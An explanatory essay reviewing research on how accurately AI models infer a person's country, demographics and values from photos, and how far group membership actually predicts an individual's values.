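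These percentages measure how often models recognize photos from a given country. An assistant doesn't know the true country, so it would need to know how often its guess is right. The two rates can differ a lot for a label that a model overuses. Kadiyala and colleagues found that all the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and that they mistook many photos from Africa and rural South America for photos from India. Suppose a model labels 78 of the 100 Indian photos "India," and also gives that label to 2% of the 21,000 photos from everywhere else. That makes 78 right labels and 420 wrong ones, so the label is correct about 16% of the time. The 2% is invented, and the example counts all 211 countries equally. India has far more people than most, so the label would be more reliable in practice. But the overuse does most damage to users from the countries that models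 recognize worst, because those users are the ones given another country's label.

An assistant that acts only on guesses it is sure of may still act on wrong ones. Kadiyala and colleagues had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then repeated the test with the pictures rotated or in grayscale. Accuracy fell for every model, but some open models reported about the same confidence as before.

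All six models are well behind current ones, which probably score higher. The results are more useful for seeing where models make errors than for estimating how many a model released this year would make.

### How well they label people

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested models' demographic guesses about 263 American users of the social network X. They began with only the username and display name, then added the short biography, one post, two more posts and finally the profile picture. They used GPT-5 for the text-only stages and GPT-4o for the stage with the picture.

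| Percentage correct | Names only | All the text | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Race or ethnicity (five categories) | 69 | 80 | 85 |
| Age (six bands) | 35 | 52 | 58 |
| All three | 23 | 41 | 49 |

Even with all the available information, the model described only about half of the users correctly on all three counts. This is close to the 48% expected if the errors were independent (0.98 × 0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.48). The age errors were mostly small, with 90% of guesses falling in the correct age band or the one next to it.

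Adding the picture raised accuracy on race only from 80% to 85%, and some of that gain may be due to the model, which changed at the same stage. Names alone had reached 69%. An assistant that ignored every photo could still guess a good deal about a user from a name and a few messages.

Overall accuracy on race again hides differences between groups. Yang and colleagues also report a macro-F1 score, which weights the five categories equally regardless of size. The macro-F1 was 0.79, below the accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the model did worse on the smaller categories. Confusion was most persistent for "Other," a varied group of 25 people who fit none of the other four categories.

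### Why some groups fare worse

Uneven training images are the most likely cause. Kadiyala and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of OpenImages, a large public photo collection. Of the photos whose location the analysts could determine, 32% came from the United States, and six Western countries together supplied 60%. The companies that make the leading models rarely publish their training data, so researchers mostly have to infer the imbalance from the models' errors.

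Those errors seem to depend more on fame than on whether a culture is Western. In the country test, India scored higher than the United States, and Japan scored higher than both. A small experiment on festivals supports this. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 pictures of fires, most of them at festivals, and told them to name the event. The models recognized Burning Man, the American desert festival, in 60% to 100% of its pictures. For Sadeh, an Iranian midwinter festival, the best model recognized 14%, and no model recognized the torch festival of the Yi people in China. But they did almost as badly on Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, where no model got more than 10%. Each festival had so few pictures that the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between Burning Man and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

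Some models in that experiment also mistook wildfires for Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. The prompt's instruction to identify a "cultural event or tradition" may have encouraged this. Instructions to tailor answers to the user's culture could similarly lead a model to find a culture in every photo.

The labels are a second problem. Buolamwini and Gebru used only "male" and "female" because the commercial systems did, and they criticized the scheme for leaving out transgender people. Yang and colleagues allowed only one race or ethnicity per person, so someone with a Nigerian mother and a Polish father would have to be labeled Black, White or "Other." Each of these labels leaves out something an assistant would need to know.

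Yang and colleagues excluded people with ambiguous or inconsistent profiles, so their test probably overstates how well the model would do with everyone. Their annotators judged race mainly from the users' selfies, so a "correct" answer usually matched other people's judgment of how someone looked, which is not always how that person identifies.

Asking the people in the pictures avoids much of this. Sony AI did so for FHIBE, a dataset it released in 2025 for testing fairness. FHIBE contains about 10,000 photos of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories, who agreed to take part and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The dataset's details can also help explain errors. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her," and Sony AI's researchers traced part of the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer who knew only that the model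 did worse on women might have added more photos of women without including a wider range of hairstyles.

Faces can also mislead a model about where a photo was taken. *Cultural awareness in vision-language models* examined how models link photos of people from six racial groups with particular countries, and found persistent biases. Kadiyala and colleagues give the example of a photo from Afghanistan where such a link could lead to a wrong answer. It includes a person whose appearance suggests another origin, and the best clue to the country is a small Afghan flag elsewhere in the picture.

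Finally, many tests use pictures that are easier to recognize than the ones people send. Kadiyala and colleagues point out that earlier collections contain many close-ups of dishes and famous monuments. Howard and colleagues tested recognition on images made to display a religious, national or economic setting. Kadiyala and colleagues instead used photos that people had uploaded for their own reasons, many of which show nothing distinctive. Building exteriors, clothing and writing in the local language were among the more useful clues, but a photo of a rug and a mass-produced sofa may contain none of them. A crucifix would help a model identify religion but would hardly narrow down the country.

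### When the picture isn't about the user

More varied training images and more careful labels could reduce all of these errors. They would help much less when a photo doesn't reflect the user's own culture. A model may correctly recognize a Buddhist temple and still be wrong to infer that the user is Buddhist, because the user may be a Methodist tourist from Ohio.

If a model labels the scene correctly with probability r, and a correct label also applies to the user with probability s, then it labels the user correctly with probability r × s. This ignores cases where a wrong scene label happens to fit the user. If s is 0.7, a model that recognizes 90% of scenes labels 63% of users correctly. Recognizing every scene would raise this only to 70%, the most that better vision could achieve. The 0.7 is only for illustration. The true value surely varies with the type of photo, being higher for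 selfies than for holiday pictures.

The two studies from 2025 can't provide this number because of their design. In the country test, the correct answer is the country indicated by the camera's GPS coordinates. If a German visitor photographs a shrine in Kyoto, "Japan" counts as correct, although it is the wrong answer about the visitor. In the social media test, annotators judged race mainly from selfies, so the person in the picture was nearly always the account's owner.

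A photo of a home may not reflect the user's cultural values. The user may not live there, since care workers, plumbers and estate agents photograph other people's homes for work. Even in the user's own home, a landlord or a spouse of another faith may have chosen what is on the walls, and a carved Buddha on the shelf may be a gift that a colleague chose for its looks.

The user's words can help show whether the decor is their own. An assistant should not assume it is when the user says "our hotel room" or "my client's kitchen." "My living room" is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the user lives there.

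Photos of other people are also difficult because the same label can be useful for one question and wrong for the next. Suppose a user sends a picture of a friend in a headscarf and asks what to bring to her wedding. If the assistant recognizes that the friend is probably Muslim, it could give a better answer, for instance by not suggesting a bottle of wine. If the user then asks whether to move in with a boyfriend before marrying him, the photo is still in the conversation, but the label describes the friend rather than the user.

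## How much a group tells about one member's values

Suppose a photo shows the user's own living room, the user hung the crucifix in it, and the assistant correctly guesses that the user is a Polish Catholic. The assistant still has to infer from that group what this user thinks about looking after a parent. How reliable that inference is depends on how much the group's members agree with one another and on whether the assistant's beliefs about the group are correct.

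### Differences between countries and within them

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) name two conditions a country must meet before it can be used as a proxy for culture. Its residents must have similar values, and those values must differ from those of people elsewhere. A country could plausibly meet both, since schools, laws and media are often national, and for most of history few people crossed borders. But people now migrate and watch the same films, and many borders never followed cultural lines. The British, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

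To test the two conditions, Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used the framework of researcher Geert Hofstede. He scored cultures on four dimensions, including individualism and power distance, the extent to which less powerful people accept inequality as normal. Depending on the dimension, only 16% to 21% of the variance (a standard measure of how spread out scores are) was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

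Even this probably overstates how much a country reveals about one person. Each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students, and averaging hides the differences among people in a sample, which are all differences within a country. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in individual survey answers, and Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. Noise in answers to single questions lowers these percentages, so country may explain somewhat more of the variance in a carefully measured value.

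*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) uses three datasets that measured values in different ways. They cover 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. There was more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high everywhere. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong.

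A share of variance is hard to picture, but it converts easily into an error of prediction. Take a value scored so that the standard deviation across everyone, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, equals 1. Someone who guesses the worldwide average for every person has a typical error of 1. If country explains 10% of the variance, someone who guesses each person's national average has a typical error of

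√(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.95.

Knowing a person's country reduces the error in estimating their values by about 5%. The reduction would be about 11% if country explained 20% of the variance in values, and about 2% if it explained 4.2%, which is Hofstede's figure.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, look at the same problem from the side of similarity. They draw each group's scores as a curve and calculate how much of the area the two curves share. If the averages of two groups are half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference, the curves overlap by 80%. Another way to picture this gap is to pick one person at random from each group. The member of the higher-scoring group has the higher score with probability

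Φ(0.5 / √2) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The United States and Yemen differ in trust in science by almost exactly this much. Yemenis trust science more, contrary to what stereotypes might suggest. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 80% of the responses are common to both countries.

Hanel and colleagues used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to the World Values Survey. They compared groups on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten basic values, several moral attitudes and trust in other people:

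| Groups compared | Average overlap (%) | Lowest overlap (%) | Measure with the lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84 | 6 | Sexual and personal morality |
| Religious denominations | 91 | 66 | Acceptance of domestic violence |
| Age groups | 96 | 65 | Stimulation |
| Income groups | 96 | 79 | Left–right politics |
| Education groups | 96 | 74 | Sexual and personal morality |
| Men and women | 97 | 90 | Stimulation |

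Country is the most informative of these labels, but on average it still isn't very informative. Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more different than similar if their responses overlap by less than half and their medians are more than half the scale apart. Fewer than 1% of comparisons met that standard, and all of those were between countries.

In Taras and colleagues' data, occupation and wealth often separated people's values better than country did. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Hanel and colleagues, however, found that values differ more between countries than between income or education groups.

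Part of the conflict comes from the data. Taras and colleagues compared averages of samples and counted differences in wealth between countries as well as within them. In the World Values Survey, people rank their household's income against others in their own country, so a rich Pakistani and a rich Norwegian are in the same group. The figures from individuals are more relevant to guessing one user's views, and they suggest that an assistant would learn even less from an expensive sofa than from a Polish newspaper.

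### Questions on which groups differ more

These averages cover many values, a few of which depend much more on the group than the others do. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity showed a pattern that would make it a good measure of culture, meaning the meanings that people in a society share. Conformity is relevant to the care-home question because Schwartz's original questionnaire counts honoring parents and elders as part of it. A user's country may therefore be a better indicator of how much the user values honoring a parent than of most other values.

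Hanel and colleagues found the largest gap in views on sexual and personal morality, which includes abortion and homosexuality. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable people consider such behavior, the median was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in both the Netherlands and Sweden. An assistant that knew which of these countries a user lived in could make a fairly confident guess about their views. But the survey covered residents of each country, so Pakistan's median may be a poor guide to the views of a user in Manchester whose clothes suggest Pakistani descent.

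A large gap doesn't always mean that two groups hold opposite views. Rwandan and Swedish responses on whether domestic violence is justifiable overlapped by only 28%, yet the average response in both countries leaned toward unjustifiable.

Religion also helps predict a person's values. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, measured cultural distances between religious groups with World Values Survey data from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religious tradition and level of commitment were culturally more alike than people who differed in these. This was true within and across countries, even when the researchers excluded overtly religious values. Nonreligious people in different countries also had values in common. However, nation predicted cultural traits better than religious tradition did.

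This evidence is mixed on how much a crucifix indicates about a user's values. It supports the idea that a Catholic in Poland and a Catholic in the Philippines share something beyond doctrine. But people's similarity depended partly on their level of commitment, and a crucifix shows affiliation more clearly than commitment. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, a summary of the study, Christians, Jews and Buddhists were also quite similar to nonreligious people in many respects, while Hindus and Druze differed from them much more.

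In some places a religious object doesn't even show that its owner claims a religion. *Cross-national variation in faith sharing across religious traditions* points out that most Japanese buy amulets and pray at shrines for good luck while saying that they aren't religious. An amulet hanging in a car in Osaka is therefore good evidence that the owner follows a custom, but not that they identify with a religion and hold its values.

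### The ecological fallacy

Someone who draws a conclusion about individuals from figures about groups commits the ecological fallacy. In its simplest form, as Taras and colleagues put it, this means "acting as if the average represents the instance." A less obvious form concerns relationships between two things, such as religion and a belief in family care. Here are two imaginary countries of equal size:

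| | Share who are religious | Religious people who favor family care | Nonreligious people who favor family care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Within each country, religious and nonreligious people favor family care at the same rate. Country A is more religious and more of its people favor family care, but something else, perhaps a shortage of care homes, accounts for the difference between the countries. An analyst who had only the national totals might wrongly conclude that religious people are more likely to favor family care.

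If an assistant already knows that the user lives in country A, the crucifix doesn't improve its guess. If it doesn't know the country, the crucifix helps a little, but only because most religious people in the example live in country A. A study that compares only national averages can't rule out this situation. Researchers have to compare individuals within Poland to learn whether religious people there differ from their neighbors on family care.

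### From a photo to a guess

The errors at each step can now go into one calculation. Suppose a model recognizes the group that a scene suggests 80% of the time, and that, when it does, the user belongs to that group 70% of the time. Suppose also that 65% of the group thinks a parent should move in with the family, compared with 50% of everyone else. These figures are for illustration. The user belongs to the guessed group with probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, so the guess that the user holds the view is right with probability

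0.56 × 0.65 + 0.44 × 0.50 ≈ 0.58.

Someone who ignored the photo and guessed that the user held the view would be right about half the time, so the whole process gains about eight percentage points. The same sum extends the earlier formula r × s, for correct recognition and a label that fits the user. If g is the share of the group that holds the view and q the share of everyone else, then the guess is right with probability

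q + r × s × (g − q).

The photo could add at most 15 points, the gap between the group and everyone else. Each uncertain step reduces what the photo adds. Even if the assistant correctly identified the user's group with certainty, the result would rise only to 65%.

A stronger cue can do much better, provided that the group also agrees more. Imagine that the user sends a selfie in a clerical collar. The model recognizes the collar 95% of the time, and 95% of the people who send such pictures are clergy and not, say, actors. If the question is whether a parent's funeral should include prayers, perhaps 90% of clergy would want them, compared with 30% of everyone else. With the same collar, the question about moving in could still divide the clergy 65 to 35:

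| | r | s | g | q | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucifix, moving in | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Clerical collar, moving in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Clerical collar, prayers at a funeral | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 84% |

The better picture improves the guess about moving in by about five points, before rounding. Changing the question improves it by twenty more.

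The calculation assumes that users whom the model places in the right group hold the view as often as the group's other members do. It also assumes that users who don't belong to the guessed group, including everyone whose scene the model mislabeled, hold the view as often as people outside that group generally do.

Either assumption could be wrong. A person who covers a wall with devotional pictures is easy to recognize as Catholic and is probably more devout than most Catholics, so the guess may be right more than 58% of the time. But people who are sure that a parent belongs at home may never ask an assistant about it. The Catholics who do ask may be the undecided ones, in which case 65% is too high.

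Users outside the group may also resemble it. If the crucifix belongs to the user's mother, the user may not be religious but grew up with someone who is. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* compared students with their relatives and friends, and found the strongest resemblances in religiosity, environmentalism and politics. A user mislabeled this way could be closer to the group than a stranger would be, which would again make the guess somewhat better than the formula suggests.

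### Are people's beliefs about groups accurate?

The calculation also assumes that 65% is the true figure for the group. An assistant has only an estimate of that figure, and the accuracy of models' estimates has to be tested separately. People's beliefs about groups have been studied for longer, but psychologists disagree about what the research shows.

Researchers test the accuracy of stereotypes by asking people about a group, for example what proportion of its members finish college, and comparing the answers with a census or a good survey. They can measure how far the estimates are from the true figures or how well the two correlate, and these measures can disagree. Suppose that 45%, 50% and 55% of people in three countries favor family care, and someone believes the figures are 20%, 50% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, but two of the three estimates are wrong by 25 points. An assistant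 with the same beliefs would rank the countries correctly but greatly overstate how likely a person from the third country is to favor family care.

Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, is the best-known defender of stereotype accuracy. In *Unasked Questions* (2018), he calls it one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, but concedes that not all stereotypes are accurate. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, a 2015 review he wrote with two colleagues, counts beliefs as accurate if their correlation with measurements is at least 0.40. When researchers average many people's beliefs about gender or racial groups, nearly all the correlations exceed 0.50, which is large by the standards of the field. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. For individuals' beliefs in the best-matched studies, 58% of the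 correlations for gender and 18% of those for race reached 0.50.

Jussim's other main claim is that people mostly set stereotypes aside when they know something relevant about the individual. The 2015 review cites an average correlation of about 0.70 between this information and people's judgments. The effect of stereotypes averages no more than 0.10, rising to 0.25 when people have no individual information. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), a summary of Jussim's book, describes errors and biases in judging people as real but usually weak and fleeting.

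This claim supports guessing from photos less than it might seem to. In Jussim's evidence, people relied less on stereotypes once they learned about the individual. An assistant that has seen a crucifix but heard nothing about the user's family has little such information, and that is when people rely on stereotypes most.

Beliefs about national character are a poor guide to people's measured personalities. For *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005), Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious versus calm. They compared these descriptions with personality test ratings of real people, made either by the people themselves or by others who knew them well. Across traits, the median correlation between perceived and measured character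 was 0.04.

Two individual raters agreed only modestly about the typical member of their culture, but the average of a whole group of raters was very stable, and men and women gave nearly the same picture. The raters therefore shared a belief about their culture, but the tests didn't support it. Their beliefs also greatly exaggerated the differences between cultures. Raters' descriptions of their own cultures put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian in conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. When people rated individuals they knew, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points. Poland was the only country whose self-image matched both kinds of test, and that match was moderate.

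Defenders of stereotype accuracy can object that the tests are a poor way to measure it. If people judge themselves against their neighbors, a punctual person in a very punctual country may report being average, and the tests would hide a real national difference. Ratings by friends don't fully avoid this, since friends usually live in the same country. The 2015 review mentions research that found high accuracy when stereotypes were compared with behavior, and acknowledges that nobody understands the discrepancy well. The objection seems weaker for values, because Fischer and Schwartz ruled out comparisons with one's own group as an explanation for their results.

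*Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of nearly 50 years of research on gender stereotypes. People correctly guessed whether men or women score higher on a trait about 85% of the time, but whether they got the size of the difference right depended on the criterion used.

The tests that come closest to values concern American politics. According to the 2015 review, Americans usually know in which direction liberals and conservatives differ, including on morals and values, but overestimate the gap by half a standard deviation or more. If the true gap is half a standard deviation and people believe it is a whole one, they will expect a random member of the higher-scoring group to outscore a random member of the other group about 76% of the time, when the true figure is 64%.

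People may exaggerate differences between groups partly because of how they learn about them. In an experiment by Hanel and colleagues, participants saw charts of two groups whose scores overlapped by 80%. Those who saw the scores drawn as curves estimated the similarity at 78% on average, while those who saw a bar chart of the two averages, the usual format in psychology journals, estimated it at 65%.

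The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object to the whole line of research on stereotype accuracy. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "60% of Catholics think this," from generic beliefs, such as "Catholics look after their parents." A generic sentence can seem true even if it fits only a minority, as "ticks spread Lyme disease" does although most ticks don't carry it. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, then asking people for percentages doesn't test them. Jussim replies in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that his critics describe a mental process and assume without testing that it leads to errors.

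Jussim is right that a doubtful process can still produce correct estimates. But Bian and Cimpian's distinction matters for advice, which rarely includes percentages. A reply that opens with "In Catholic families, children look after their parents" gives no rate to check, and the reader will probably assume it applies to nearly all Catholic families.

### People misjudge their own neighbors

In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) tested how well people know what their compatriots think, using nationally representative surveys in 60 countries that contain over 80% of the world's population. They compared actual support for two policies with what people thought the support was. One policy was a basic right, letting women work outside the home. The other was affirmative action, which here meant giving women priority when hiring for leadership positions.

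Bursztyn and colleagues report that people around the world misjudged support for the basic right and for affirmative action. In less gender-equal countries, people underestimated support for both, especially among men. In more gender-equal countries, they underestimated support for the basic right and overestimated support for affirmative action, especially among women.

A later version of the paper identifies three distortions: people assume that others think as they do, give too much weight to the minority view, and stereotype men and women. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the last two drive the global pattern. Overweighting the minority view pulls estimates toward the middle, so if 90% of a country supports a woman's right to work, people might guess 70%. Gender stereotyping could explain why people in more equal countries overestimate women's support for affirmative action. *Misperception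 of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men* examines the idea that men overestimate their peers' support for unequal gender roles, and so resist change.

These results suggest that people can share a mistaken belief about their own group, which weakens the defense of cultural guessing that relies on members' agreement. A Polish user, for example, might wrongly believe that most Poles expect children to take in their parents. Developers who ask local people what their compatriots value could build the same mistakes into an assistant. A survey that asks people for their own views avoids this problem, though some respondents may not answer honestly.

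### An accurate average and one member

Jussim and his colleagues rightly argue that a stereotype can be true of a group without fitting everyone in it. Critics often call stereotypes false because of the exceptions, which they say confuses the group with its members. A warm day in Juneau doesn't refute the belief that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. But an accurate belief about a group also isn't enough to establish what is true of one member. The belief about Alaska can be correct without settling whether Juneau or Boston will be colder on a particular day in January.

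The high correlations in the stereotype research mostly describe groups or their attributes, not individual members. Suppose an assistant knew every country's average on some value exactly, so that its beliefs about countries correlated perfectly with the measurements. If country explains 10% of the variance among individuals, the assistant's guesses about individual users would still correlate with their actual values at only √0.10 ≈ 0.32. The other 90% of the variance is among people in the same country, and national averages can't predict it.

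A group average can still be a reasonable starting point when nothing else is available, as Jussim argues. If there is a 58% chance that the user wants the mother to move in, that is the assistant's best guess. But the assistant doesn't have to guess, and a reply that assumes the user holds this view would be wrong for 42 users in 100. "Many Catholic families prefer to care for a parent at home" could be accurate, but "You'll want to keep her at home" attributes to this user a view that the photo barely makes more likely.

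Details the user shares soon become better evidence than the group figure. If the user mentions that the mother has always dreaded being a burden, or that the two of them can't spend a weekend together without a fight, that probably bears more on the decision than anything on the wall. For the same reason, a value profile, which draws on what the person has said or chosen, is a more promising basis for a guess than nationality or religion.

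## What values models attribute to people in pictures

An assistant that guesses a user's values from a photo relies on links its model has learned between visible settings and beliefs. Its guesses may not match the values that people in such settings report. Howard and colleagues tested this on a large scale by asking models what values a person in a picture holds and comparing the answers with surveys.

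### One person in many settings

Each image set shows the same computer-generated person in places of worship for six religions, scenes from eight countries, or homes at three income levels. The homes come from Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from 63 countries that records each family's income. There are about 59,800 images in 10,300 sets.

The prompts told each model to use the religious, national or socioeconomic context and list the person's moral, ethical or political values. Each model answered three prompts per image, repeating each prompt three times, for a total of about 538,000 answers. The six main models and three other sizes of one of them produced 4.8 million answers altogether.

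In one example, Google's Gemma 3 listed the moral values of a young white man pictured in two different homes. The list included compassion, equality and social justice when he stood in a low-income home, and ambition, tradition, respect and loyalty when he stood in a high-income one.

Comparing a single pair of lists can be misleading because models often answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers therefore measured how much two lists differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Gemma 3's lists for the same person in two settings differed by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.47 for repeated lists about the same image. For LLaVA-v1.6, an older model, the figures were 0.91 and 0.89, so nearly all of its variation was random. Someone who read only a few of its answers could easily mistake that randomness for a cultural stereotype.

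### Comparing the answers with surveys

GPT-5.4 sorted the listed values into the six moral foundations. If a model lists tradition, obedience, honesty and kindness, and the first two count as authority, the authority share of that answer is 0.5. Howard and colleagues averaged these shares for each setting and compared them with the World Values Survey and a moral foundations questionnaire. They kept only authority, loyalty and purity, the foundations on which the two surveys agree, so their comparison can't show whether models misjudge how much people value care or fairness.

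Shares of a list and averages of survey answers are on different scales, so the researchers compared rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's rank in the model's answers and its rank in the survey. With five countries, a model that swaps two neighbors in the ranking and gets the rest right has a ρ of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A completely reversed ranking gives −1.

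These are the correlations for the six main models, averaged over the three foundations and the three types of values:

| | Nationality, moral foundations questionnaire | Nationality, World Values Survey | Religion, World Values Survey | Income, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.43 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
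| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| InternVL3 8B | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

No model did best in more than one column. A model's fit to one survey is also a poor predictor of its fit to the other, even for the same kind of setting. This is partly because the columns cover different countries and only a few of them, five in the first and six in the second. The religion column has five settings and the income column only three.

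Most of these numbers are very uncertain because there are so few settings. Gemma 3's correlation for loyalty in the first column was 0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.0. Qwen3.6's results for loyalty and purity in that column are more certain, since their intervals are well above zero.

A high rank correlation can also rest on trivial differences, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. LLaVA-v1.6 fits the World Values Survey best on nationality, yet its authority shares for the eight countries ranged only from 0.10 to 0.12. In a multiple-choice test, it identified the right country only 23% of the time.

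### Income and respect for authority

On how support for authority varies with income, all six models correlated negatively with the survey, from −0.33 to −0.83. Howard and colleagues describe this as a reversal, since poorer respondents endorse authority more, while the models attribute that value more to people in richer homes. The pattern held for both genders and all three age groups in every model, and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and race.

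In the survey, however, the link between income and support for authority is tiny. On a scale where higher scores mean more support, the average was −0.65 for people with low incomes, −0.68 for those with middle incomes and −0.65 for those with high incomes. The gap between Germany and China on the same scale is 0.90, thirty times the largest gap between income groups. The models seem to rely on a link that barely appears in the survey. For example, authority made up 11% of the values Qwen2.5-VL listed for people in low-income homes and 22% of those it listed for people in the other homes.

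The income groups also don't match exactly, because the survey measures income relative to each country, while Dollar Street uses a scale that is comparable across countries. Dollar Street's poorest homes are probably concentrated in poor countries. Correcting for this might make the models look worse, because respondents in India and Morocco endorse authority more than those in Germany and the United States.

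The survey's authority items include confidence in the police and the statement about adult children's duty to care for their parents. A model with this bias might therefore be more likely to assume that a user whose living room looks expensive feels that duty. But the statement about parents is only one of 17 authority items, so the overall result is weak evidence about that view.

### People depicted as Middle Eastern

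Howard and colleagues also checked every pair of settings to see whether the model and the survey ranked the same one higher. Random guessing would match the survey half the time. Across the income settings, Gemma 3 agreed with the survey in 85% of comparisons when the person looked Black, but in 19% when the person looked Middle Eastern. Qwen3.6 agreed in 11% of comparisons for people who looked Middle Eastern, compared with 48% to 67% for the other groups. InternVL3 and LLaVA-v1.6 also fell below chance for people who looked Middle Eastern, at 33% and 37%, while Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo did not.

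Near-ties in the survey can't explain these gaps, because the researchers used the same survey ranking for every race. Poor image editing is also an unlikely cause, because the pictures of Middle Eastern people scored highest on an automated check of how faithfully the editing preserved the person.

The researchers suggest that the models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their income. Gemma 3's lists for an old Middle Eastern woman fit this idea, since tradition appeared at all three income levels. But the idea doesn't explain agreement scores of 11% and 19%. If the setting made no difference, agreement should be close to 50%, so scores this low mean that the models mostly ranked the settings the wrong way around.

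A related failure appeared in American settings, where Gemma 3 matched the moral foundations questionnaire in 61% of comparisons for Middle Eastern people and in 81% to 94% for everyone else. Qwen3.6 and Molmo had similar gaps. The values Gemma 3 attributed to a young white man in the United States included ambition, patriotism and adventure, while those it attributed to a Middle Eastern man in the same kind of setting included tradition, honor, modesty and piety.

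The questionnaire figures average all American respondents, so the comparison could penalize a model for reflecting a real difference between groups. Even so, the researchers varied only the person in the pictures, and a Middle Eastern appearance is poor evidence of piety.

The person's face didn't always override the setting. On average, the models fit the religion data about equally well whether or not the person's race matched the stereotype for the building, as with a Middle Eastern person in a mosque. Gemma 3 was again an exception and did worst on pictures of white people.

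### Words, pictures and model size

To find out how much the picture mattered, Howard and colleagues replaced it with a short description of the setting, such as "a person in a Christian church." Four models gave usable answers. Without the image, Qwen2.5-VL's correlation with the survey on religion fell from 0.41 to 0.04, and Molmo's on income fell from 0.50 to 0.10. But on nationality, three of the four models fit the moral foundations questionnaire better without a picture. The models seem to get most of the information they use about nationality from the country's name, while a photo of a temple or a home gives them information that a short description lacks.

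The average correlation between income and authority was −0.54 with images and −0.18 without them. The researchers conclude that the models learned this association mainly from text and that pictures strengthen it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Molmo's correlation became positive without the image, while Qwen2.5-VL's became more negative.

The main prompts also told the models to use the setting, which a user sending a photo of a loose rug would not do. Without that instruction, the difference between religious settings in Qwen2.5-VL's lists of ethical values fell from 0.60 to 0.23, while Gemma 3's fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. All six models still showed the negative correlation between income and authority. So the instruction explains some of the variation, but models can also attribute different values to the same person without it. *Cultural counterfactuals*, Thoughtworks'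 summary of the project behind the images, reports that stereotypical bias typically increases when the visual information is ambiguous.

Larger models did not do clearly better. The researchers tested InternVL3 at four sizes, from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). From smallest to largest, its correlations for income and authority were −1.00, −0.67, −0.50 and −0.67, and its fit on nationality and religion showed no steady trend. The models behind the leading assistants are probably much larger, so this result may not apply to them.

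Yadav and colleagues had earlier compared pictures with words more directly. Besides giving models a typical picture of a country, they asked the same survey questions with prompts that named the country and told the model to answer as someone from there. For each question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers, pᵢ, with the shares of respondents who chose them, qᵢ. Their similarity score is 1 − JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

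JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ),

and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The score is 1 if the two sets of percentages are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common. If everyone in a country agrees with a statement and the model is split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, the score is still 0.69.

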